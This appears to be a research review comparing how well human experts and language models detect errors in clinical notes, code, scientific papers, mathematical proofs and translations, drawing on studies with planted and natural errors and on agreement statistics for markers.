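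A model with a high detection rate and many false alarms may just be biased towards answering "error". *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests for this by presenting the correct and the corrupted version of the same note. The models found the relevant passage but gave both versions the same verdict. The same model could favour "error" in one language and "no error" in another.

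The notes also give some evidence on whether models had been exposed to the test questions before. The exam cases come from MedQA, the same public collection that Recchia and colleagues used, while the hospital notes were private. o1-preview was right on 73% of the exam cases but only 58% of the hospital notes, and Ben Abacha and colleagues think its training data may explain the gap. If so, some of o3-mini's lead over the clinicians on Adversarial MedQA could also come from earlier exposure to the questions, since o3-mini is from the same family of OpenAI models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the hospital notes (75%) than on the exam cases (68%), so earlier exposure does not explain the models' scores in general.

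Results on radiology reports are also mixed. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues seeded 200 reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists 89.3%, and less senior doctors 80.0%. A careful proofreader could spot many of these errors. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models on clinically relevant errors without first showing them any examples, and both failed.

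### Critic models and paid reviewers

The best-known early claim that models find more errors than people comes from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. Other contractors then reviewed the code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT (a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques). The human reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it and consult manuals.

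Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. The chance of catching a bug rose with the number of problems a critique listed, so the models' advantage came partly from listing more. But this also led the models to report nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. The reviewers were the contractors OpenAI actually used to train ChatGPT, not the best available programmers, and the researchers thought that some people could surely outperform the models.

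Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap between this result and the near-perfect performance of the programmers in *FindTheFlaws*. Those programmers judged short programs against a precise specification and had to produce a test case that a bad program would fail. OpenAI's reviewers had to decide for themselves what might be wrong with an answer to an everyday request, and could stop whenever they thought they had found enough.

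In another test, reviewers edited critiques drafted by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than unaided people's. CriticGPT also helped with tasks other than code. The researchers ran it on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed its critique to a second contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave such answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from contractors noticing real errors, and some may come from their going along with plausible complaints.

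On the hardest material, critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy, because the critic could not find the bugs either. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code.

Teams of this kind depend on people noticing when the model is wrong, which experts do not always do. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, planted errors in the judge's ratings before experts checked them. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

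## Errors planted in scientific papers

Medical journals were planting errors in manuscripts to test their reviewers long before language models could read a paper. These experiments provide a human baseline for finding the flaws in a long manuscript without knowing how many there are, which is harder than marking one solution.

### Reviewers at medical journals

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, 1998), every reviewer for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* received a made-up report of a drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. Its conclusion was that intravenous propranolol eased migraine pain. Of the 262 reviewers, 203 returned a review. They missed two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. The 117 who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance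 found 17%.

*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) reports a similar trial at a general medical journal. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number significantly. Reviewers who did not know they were in an experiment did not do noticeably better or worse than the others.

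The largest trial was at the BMJ, where 607 reviewers agreed to review three papers over several months. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors of method. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

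Training helped reviewers a little in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop and another received a self-taught course. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the self-taught group found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A Cochrane review of 10 studies of reviewer training also concludes that it may improve error detection slightly.

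These counts cover only the errors that reviewers wrote down. Two or three flaws were enough to reject the BMJ papers, and the 2004 paper acknowledges that some reviewers may have stopped there. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a BMJ experiment with eight inserted errors (probably Godlee's) recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. That review would score three out of eight, although its verdict was right. But stopping early can't explain all of the misses, because the reviewers who wanted to accept the migraine paper had no such reason to stop, and they found the fewest errors.

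### Models given altered papers

The closest AI equivalent of the BMJ trials is in psychology. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 papers, drawing on a list of 62 kinds of error that includes faulty statistics, poor measures and unsupported causal claims. Several versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, along with two commercial review tools, reviewed the papers between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, with 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught the fewest, with 30. All the systems together caught 93.

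GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch those 71 errors, or about 51 per paper, while Reviewer3 made 125 in total. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct. The systems that commented more generally caught more errors, but GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off made 704 comments and caught 66.

The score of 71 also depends on how hard Litvak chose to make the test. The models easily found the first batch of errors, so Litvak replaced them with harder ones over several rounds. A language model decided which comments matched which errors, and Litvak checked only some of the errors and matches by hand. Still, the result is probably not due to chance. Litvak cites a University of Chicago group that planted errors in papers from eight fields and found 71.6% of them with its best system.

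All seven errors that no system caught were made by deleting text from a paper. In one case, Litvak removed the details of the study's pre-registration (a public plan filed in advance) and a statement that the paper reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. An altered sentence often contradicts something elsewhere in the paper, but to notice a deletion, the reader may have to know what should have been there. Litvak points to an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had the original document.

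Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the detection rate for omissions is unknown. It is also debatable whether some of the seven are errors. A study can be sound even if the paper does not mention pre-registration, so the systems failed to raise a good question rather than missing a mistake. People are not good at spotting omissions either. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

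Models do worse when they can list only a few passages that might contain an error. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert 713 errors into machine-learning papers, each undermining one of its paper's key claims. The models under test then listed the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its top three guesses 19.2% of the time and among its top ten 39.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had it in its top ten 19.8% of the time. These models are older than Litvak's best, which may explain some of the difference, but the limit on guesses probably matters too.

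Weaker models miss most planted errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the manuscript's claims. In ordinary reviews, neither model noticed any sentence that reversed the direction of a trend. Giving the models the figures lowered their detection rate, and half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures the models had not received.

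### Severity and false alarms

A Cambridge-led team (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both error detection and false alarms by AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made four copies of each. They left one copy unchanged and used a language model to insert up to four errors into each of the others, 357 errors in all. The errors were of four types and three levels of severity. Twelve AI systems, including the team's own, Skepthical, then reviewed the copies.

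The table gives the share of errors caught, averaged over all the systems except two small open-weight models that caught almost nothing.

| | Astrophysics: subtle | Astrophysics: clear | Astrophysics: blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Machine learning: clear | Machine learning: blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
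| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The systems caught blatant errors most often, but on average they did no better on "clear" errors than on "subtle" ones, partly because of how the team defined the levels. A subtle general error is a slip such as "affect" for "effect", which a language model spots easily. A clear one might be a reference to "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else in the paper, which a reviewer can catch only by noticing that something is missing. The three strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

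Many of the subtle errors would not affect a paper's conclusions. For example, one abstract gives the top of a range as 0.35, while the body gives 0.34. The misquoted citations are often closer to errors that both matter and are easy to miss. One edit deleted the words "for several leptonic channels" from a description of earlier work, so that a result about some kinds of dark-matter annihilation seemed to cover all kinds. Reviewers often have to open the cited paper to see such a mistake, which is probably why detection was lowest for citation errors. Skepthical, which downloads and reads cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no advantage in machine learning, where the other models' training seemed to cover the literature better.

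To measure false alarms, the team looked at the complaints that each system made about the clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% were false. This is a share of complaints, while the false-alarm rates in the earlier experiments were shares of sound papers. The figure is also probably too low, because a language model discarded complaints that were tentative or open to interpretation before any checking, and the final count of false complaints leaves out those that the AI judges found ambiguous. The judges' verdicts on whether a general complaint was false correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for their verdicts on whether a review had found a planted error. One researcher checked the judges' work on a single paper and agreed with 127 of 132 verdicts, but these covered only the detection of planted errors.

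Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The team tested these complaints with Skepthical's own mathematics checker, which might favour Skepthical. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and only three counted as false under the team's procedure. Either those papers already contained several real faults each, or the procedure was too lenient.

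The models' results depended heavily on the prompt. When it only asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. A 471-word prompt that named the four types of error raised these figures to 69%, 53% and 21%, but the share of false complaints also rose, from 1–9% to 17–27%. A much longer prompt with detailed instructions brought false complaints back down to 3–6%. With that prompt, Gemini's detection rate rose further, to 37%, while GPT-5.5's fell back to 61%. In machine learning, the longer prompt did not reduce false complaints in this way.

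### How far the comparison goes

Reviewers in the medical trials found about 25% to 35% of the serious errors, and the best AI systems of 2026 found 70% or more of the planted ones. The real difference in ability is probably smaller than this gap.

One reason is that many of the AI systems had instructions listing the kinds of error to look for, while the BMJ reviewers had the journal's standard guidance. The fairest comparison is with models that were asked only for a referee report, which caught between 11% and 64% of the errors in the Cambridge audit. An average medical reviewer would fall in the middle of that range.

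Human reviewers also have to advise the editor on whether a paper is important and whether to publish it, and an editor has no use for 51 comments. Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. A single model call in the Cambridge audit took one or two minutes, and Skepthical took 24, but a model can check every number in a paper, however tedious the work. Experts whose only task is to look for errors can do much better than the journal reviewers did. In *FindTheFlaws*, they caught more than 80% of the errors in four of the five fields, although they read much shorter texts.

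The errors also differed. Those in the BMJ papers were faults in how the researchers had designed, run or reported a trial. Zubeldia and colleagues inserted errors that a reader can check, such as a changed sign or a number that disagrees with a table, and excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments. People seem to be especially bad at cross-checking details. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. The errors in Litvak's study are more like those in the BMJ papers, so its result is better evidence that models can beat a typical reviewer at finding faults of method.

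But the reviewers in these trials were not always specialists in the paper's topic. Schroter's team chose papers on trials of medical records and communication because these topics matter in every branch of medicine, so the papers mainly tested the reviewers' knowledge of research methods. The reviewer trials are also about 20 years old or more, and none used psychology, astrophysics or machine-learning papers.

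Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. When someone changes "14 galaxies" to "140" in an abstract, the number in the body of the paper is still 14. A researcher who makes a real mistake early on may carry it through every table, leaving no contradiction to notice. But some planted errors are so trivial that a sensible reviewer would not mention them, which makes detection rates misleadingly low.

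### Errors nobody planted

One way around this problem is to look for errors in papers that experts have already reviewed. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers published at two leading machine-learning conferences and in one journal. They told it to report only objective mistakes, not matters of opinion such as novelty. After a second GPT-5 pass removed reports that looked wrong, the checker had reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. More than half of the reported mistakes were in mathematics or formulas.

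The researchers then checked all 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They judged 86 of these to be substantive, meaning that the mistake could change some results or how readers interpret them. One paper described a dataset of about 0.3 million word pairs as having 30 million. In another, a step in a proof did not follow. Most of the rest were minor, such as a typo in a formula or a reference to the wrong table.

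The checker labelled 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and 62 of these were among the 86 that the researchers judged substantive. The kappa was about 0.66, so the checker was fairly good at identifying which mistakes mattered. But the researchers had built the checker, and they were not always experts on the papers they checked. They also picked the 60 papers from those in which the checker had reported at least one substantive mistake, so serious mistakes are probably less common in the full collection. The checker reported at least one substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published.

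The checker missed mistakes as well, finding 60% of the 90 errors the researchers inserted into copies of five of their own papers. If it also misses about 40% of natural errors, the published papers contain more mistakes than it reported.

These results show that many mistakes survive expert review and that a model can find some of them, but not that the model is better than the reviewers. Authors can correct mistakes before publication if reviewers point them out, so the mistakes left in a published paper are mainly those that reviewers missed, did not bother to mention or could not persuade the authors to fix. The model gets credit for finding these, but the reviewers get none for mistakes that they caught and the model would have missed. A fair test would give the model and the reviewers the same uncorrected manuscript.

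*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed 253 submissions. Human experts then reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, without seeing the AI reviews. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Some of Gemini's gap may come from the selection, because the experts reviewed only papers the models had scored highly.

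Alharbi also compared human and model scores on the same papers. Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected manuscripts an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. The two open-weight models, given only the text, scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2.

Neither comparison counts the errors that people and models each found in the same paper, but the Agents4Science reviews include examples of what each noticed. One model noticed that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Gemini called another paper "technically flawless", but the human expert pointed out that its experiments did not fully cover the three datasets and suspected that the authors had reported only the favourable results.

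## Proofs and translations marked by both experts and models

An experimenter who plants an error knows where it is and roughly how much it matters, but ordinary markers have to work out both. A marker who finds a gap in a proof must decide whether it should lose one mark or all of them, and a reviser who notices an odd phrase in a translation must decide whether it would mislead a reader. Two markers can therefore see the same faults and still disagree, because they have different severity thresholds, meaning the point at which they consider a fault serious. Mathematics competitions and translation research use trained markers and detailed marking schemes to keep this threshold steady, and both fields now have large sets of work that people and models have marked.

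### Correct or incorrect

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest marking scheme, in which a proof is either correct or incorrect. Thirteen people labelled 5,062 proofs written by language models. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, or had reached the last stage of selection for it. They had an official solution where one was available, gave a reason for each verdict, and could decline a proof that was too convoluted to judge. They judged 43% of the proofs correct.

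An error can be as small as one reversed inequality sign. In one proof, DeepSeek's R1 showed that an expression X is at least 3 − S/3, where S is another expression, and that S is at least 3. It concluded that X is at least 2. But 3 − S/3 gets smaller as S grows, so it is at most 2, and the argument doesn't rule out X being below 2.

About a tenth of the proofs went to two markers, who gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each marker was right about 95% of the time. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one marker had overlooked an error, rather than because the instructions were unclear. Such a mistake always passes a flawed proof. If every disagreement arose this way, each marker missed roughly 8% or 9% of the flawed proofs. The true rate is probably higher, because errors that both markers overlooked didn't cause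 disagreements.

On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time in a single attempt and 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4% and 88.1%. GPT-4.1 reached 61.4%, less than the 64% that a judge would get by rejecting every proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues compare these figures with the human 90.4% and conclude that GPT-5 is on a par with people. That conclusion depends on how accurate the labels are. Most labels come from one person, so GPT-5's 89.3%, like the human 90.4%, is largely a rate of agreement with a single marker. If 5% of those labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent, GPT-5 was right on about 94% of proofs in one attempt and 95% in five, which is level with the markers. If the labels were nearly perfect, GPT-5's 89.3% would compare with an estimated 95% for the markers, and the markers would be better.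 The first case fits the way the corpus was built, but the test set is too small to settle a difference of a few points, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's single attempt runs from about 86% to 93%.

The result also depends on the material. On 560 solutions to undergraduate competition problems, agreement with the human labels fell to 83.6% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while o4-mini stayed at 83.8%. There is no separate figure for how often two people agree on these solutions. Three of the four models that marked one another's proofs did worst on their own. For example, o3 gave the right verdict on only 77% of its own proofs. A model that makes a mistake when writing a proof apparently tends to miss it when marking.

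After several hundred proofs, the researchers began giving the markers a summary of each proof, written by o4-mini, that pointed out possible gaps and missing steps but gave no verdict. The markers reported that this made them faster and better at finding errors. To check whether it also biased them, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the markers' before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is good evidence that the markers did not simply defer to the model. But if the summaries had helped them catch many more of the errors that o4-mini finds, agreement should also have risen, so either the gain in accuracy was small or the comparison was too coarse to detect it.

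### Marks out of seven

Olympiad markers give each solution 0 to 7 points, and most solutions get either 5 to 7 for an essentially correct proof or 0 to 2 for a failed one. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can mark on this scale. Experts marked 840 solutions, one from each of 14 public models for each of 60 problems. An automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked the same solutions using a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Across the 14 models, the grader's average mark for a model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

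The correlation on the harder problems was 0.87 for 170 internal systems that Google developed while preparing for the 2025 IMO. Luong and colleagues do not explain the drop. The internal systems may have been closer to one another in quality than the 14 public models from several companies, which would make them harder to rank.

All three correlations compare averages over 30 problems, not marks for single proofs. Averaging makes random marking errors about five and a half times smaller, so a grader can rank models well while misjudging many of their proofs. The same researchers also had models sort 1,000 individual solutions into correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the experts' category 54% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. The automatic grader also tended to give higher marks than the experts,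 which a correlation does not show.

The grader was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh. One solution showed that a quantity A is at least as large as B and at least as large as C, then concluded that B is at least as large as C, which does not follow. Luong and colleagues report that the grader often missed errors of this kind, which invalidate a proof but read smoothly. Another solution used an approach that the marking guidelines did not cover. Its key lemma was false as written because it left out a condition, but with the condition restored, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the argument worked. The expert gave it 6 out of 7, while the grader marked the whole solution wrong.

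Only the first of these is a failure to detect an error. In the second case, the grader was right that the lemma was false. The expert saw that the repair was easy and treated the omission as a slip, as olympiad markers usually would.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (October 2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had five experts mark 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts who marked the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The best automatic grader took the median of five marks by o3, which had a reference solution and the experts' own marking scheme. It came within one point of the expert mark 77.7% of the time. Its marks were neither too high nor too low on average, so general harshness or leniency does not explain the gap of about ten percentage points.

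The researchers read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs had differed from the expert mark by two points or more. The grader's marks were too high about as often as they were too low. It gave too many marks to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal gaps as minor omissions. It gave too few marks when it penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, deducted marks twice for the same flaw, or required a justification for trivial steps.

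Polished but wrong proofs are a bigger problem when a model has neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution. Without either, o3's marks were within one point of the experts' only 49.5% of the time, and it overmarked proofs in the 0 to 2 range by about 1.7 points.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked generously. The model separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it almost never gave less than 3 out of 7, even to solutions that the experts had given 0. On a set of solutions to problems from 2025 olympiads, it was within one point of the human mark 32% of the time. A grader that always gave the most common mark would have been that close 56% of the time.

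The researchers then had Gemini study human solutions to each problem and write a detailed marking scheme before marking. With the best version of this scheme, 67% of its marks were within one point of the experts', compared with 29% when it had human solutions but no scheme. The correlation between its marks and the experts' rose much less, from 0.66 to 0.79. Gemini had already ranked the solutions fairly well, and its first marks were wrong largely because its original instructions did not convey how little credit an olympiad gives to an unfinished proof. Those instructions described each mark in two or three words, such as "minor progress" for 2 points. Mahdavi and colleagues think the choice between 6 and 7, the top two marks, can be a matter of taste.

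### Research proofs and student proofs

Unlike olympiad problems, research mathematics needs a lot of specialist knowledge, and markers often have no known solution to consult. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level questions from mathematicians, who marked the models' answers to their own questions on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). To check how reliable such marks are, the researchers had other people mark some of the answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of marks.

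The two marks were identical in 56.2% of the pairs and within one point in 89.6%, though on a four-point scale, two people picking marks at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. Markers agreed in 93.7% of comparisons on whether the final result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the answer contained faulty logic.

The researchers examined the disagreements and found that the second marker had sometimes failed an answer because it relied on a theorem the marker did not know, even though the theorem existed and applied. The usual mistake in the Open Proof Corpus was the opposite, with markers passing proofs that contained errors. The expert had reason to be suspicious of an unfamiliar theorem, because models often cite results that do not exist. In about a quarter of the comparisons, the markers disagreed about whether an answer contained an invented fact.

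Schmitt and colleagues expect the mathematicians who wrote the questions to make this mistake much less often, because they know the literature on their own problems. If so, 56% understates the reliability of the benchmark's main marks. But it may be a fair estimate for mathematicians who mark work slightly outside their specialty, as many experts who check AI answers do. The study did not have an AI judge mark the proofs, so it doesn't show whether a model would have recognised the theorems.

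*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared human and AI marking in an undergraduate computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on o3-mini each marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question, choosing a category from a rubric for each answer. Both assistants were experienced in the course but not subject experts in this report's sense.

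The two assistants chose the same category for the quality of the solution 87% of the time. The model matched the graduate 67% of the time and the undergraduate 63%. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the model agreed with each of them only 33%.

The researchers' reading of the disagreements suggests that the model is a better judge of proofs than these figures alone indicate. Disagreements between assistants often arose because one of them had missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found the errors correctly but put the answer in a worse category, typically because it treated as major an error that the assistant considered minor. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's.

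Agreement may have been so low on the last part of the question because it built on the earlier parts. A human marker can forgive a mistake that a student has carried forward, while a model that applies the rubric strictly may penalise it again. Mahinpei and colleagues do not report how many errors each marker missed, so the study does not show that o3-mini was better at finding them. It did find a large difference between the two kinds of disagreement, which cannot be seen from the agreement rate alone.

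### Major and minor errors in translation

Translation researchers build the severity threshold into the marking. In the most detailed scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a professional annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text (a span), assigns it to a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and labels it major or minor. A major error changes the meaning enough to confuse or mislead a reader. A minor error loses no meaning, but is noticeable or makes the text less clear or natural. The penalty is usually 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error.

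In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) gave the same task to four language models. They compared the models with professionals on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, which three rounds of annotators had marked independently for a 2023 research competition.

Agreement between two annotators is measured by an F1 score, which is twice the number of matching errors divided by the sum of the errors each one marked. Two errors match if their marked spans share at least one character. If one annotator marks ten minor errors on a page, another marks eight, and three of these match, the score is 2 × 3 / 18, or 0.33. The table gives the average score for pairs of human annotators and for each model paired with a human.

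| | Two humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On major errors, the two best models come very close to the humans, although the remaining gap is statistically significant. On minor errors, the models match a professional at most about half as well as another professional does. But the professionals also agree little with each other, since an F1 of 0.33 means that one annotator does not mark most of the minor errors that another marks. Krippendorff's alpha for the overall quality scores was also well below 0.667, the minimum commonly required for even tentative conclusions. Almaghout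 and colleagues doubt that this threshold is realistic for such a difficult and subjective task, but human agreement this low is still a weak standard for testing a model.

Minor errors in this scheme do not change the meaning, so they are not subtle errors, and the models' weakness on them matters more for close comparisons. Suppose one translation system makes three major and four minor errors per page, for a penalty of 19, and another makes one major and six minor errors, for a penalty of 11. A judge that detects only major errors gives them penalties of 15 and 5, and ranks them correctly. If two better systems make no major errors, but one makes two minor errors per page and the other makes five, the same judge gives both a penalty of zero and cannot rank them. Almaghout and colleagues argue that minor errors increasingly decide rankings as systems improve, so a weakness that hardly affected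 the results five or ten years ago can now determine which system ranks higher.

Part of the gap on minor errors may come from the method. The models had to say where each error began and ended, and at least 80% of the positions they gave did not match the words they quoted. The researchers corrected the positions by searching the text for the quoted words and using the first match. This works well for a long phrase, but if a model flagged a misplaced comma, the search would move the mark to the first comma in the passage. The models' scores for punctuation are therefore probably too low, and their scores for other very short errors may be too. Misplaced marks cannot explain the whole gap, because humans also agreed with one another much better than with the models on how many minor errors a passage contained, and that count does not depend on position.

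Disagreement about severity is another part of the explanation. Gemini's score is 0.43 for errors of any kind, 0.43 for major errors and 0.17 for minor ones. If Gemini and the humans had always given the same severity to the errors they both marked, the overall score would lie between the scores for major and minor errors, and it could reach 0.43 only if there were almost no minor errors. So they must have marked many of the same passages but given them different severities. The same is true of the human pairs, whose overall score of 0.51 is higher than their score for either severity.

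The near-tie on major errors did not hold in a private collection covering 70 language pairs, where Gemini did better than the humans on major errors (0.24 against 0.20) and worse on minor ones (0.19 against 0.27). The human annotators agreed with one another least on the 32 pairs without English, which is also where Gemini did best relative to them. Its overall scores agreed with the annotators significantly better than the annotators agreed with one another in 20 of those pairs, but in only five of the 38 pairs with English.

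For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the two rounds of human scores were almost unrelated, and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. This probably reflects the quality of the annotators' work more than Gemini's ability. The most likely reason is that one round was done badly. In such a case, a model can exceed human–human agreement because it agrees with the careful annotator more than the careless annotator does. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating such results as a reason to replace people.

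On translations from a 2025 competition, marked under a simpler scheme, the models fell behind humans on major errors too. Humans matched each other with a score of 0.32, while the models matched the humans with a score of 0.21 or 0.22. One possible reason is that the 2023 annotations had been public long enough to be in the models' training data, while the 2025 ones had not. But Gemini did well on major errors in the private collection, which was never public, so differences in language and marking scheme may matter more.

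The models failed most clearly on Egyptian Arabic, where neither taste nor an unclear marking scheme can explain their disagreement with the human annotators. About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Annotators and models both had instructions to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety. The humans did so, and their alpha with one another was above 0.90. The models gave high scores because the translations were accurate in other respects, and their alpha with the humans was negative.

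These results come from four fairly modest AI judges. Their training data ended between June 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in two and set it to low in a third. Stronger models may do better on minor errors, but this study cannot show by how much.

### Missed errors and different thresholds

A difference in thresholds alone can produce low agreement. Suppose two markers find the same flaw in each of 20 proofs. One rates five of the flaws as major, and the other rates those five and another seven as major. They agree on 13 of the 20, and their kappa is only 0.36, although neither missed a flaw. The cause is clear because all seven disagreements go in the same direction. If the markers had overlooked errors at random, some disagreements would have gone each way.

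By this test, much of the disagreement over proofs comes from where each marker sets the threshold. In the computer science course, the model was consistently harsher than the assistants. On olympiad proofs, Gemini was consistently more lenient than the experts until it had a detailed marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave their grader a newly written marking scheme instead of the one the experts had used, it agreed with the experts less, although the model and the proofs were the same. Agreement therefore partly reflects whether the model and the experts use the same marking scheme.

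The two biases may run in opposite directions because the marking standards differed. The course let students skip routine steps, while olympiads give almost nothing for a promising but unfinished argument. A model with one default standard somewhere between the two would look harsh on the coursework and lenient on the olympiad proofs. The studies used different models, so this is only a possible explanation, but it is a reason to distrust general claims that AI judges are too strict or too lenient.

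Thresholds do not explain every disagreement, however. Once a grader's average mark is right, as it was for the one Ma's group built, the remaining large gaps are more likely to be real mistakes. Giving high marks to proofs whose central claims are false is certainly a mistake, and so is failing to notice the wrong variety of Arabic. In both cases, the models gave credit to work that was good in most visible respects but failed on one decisive point.

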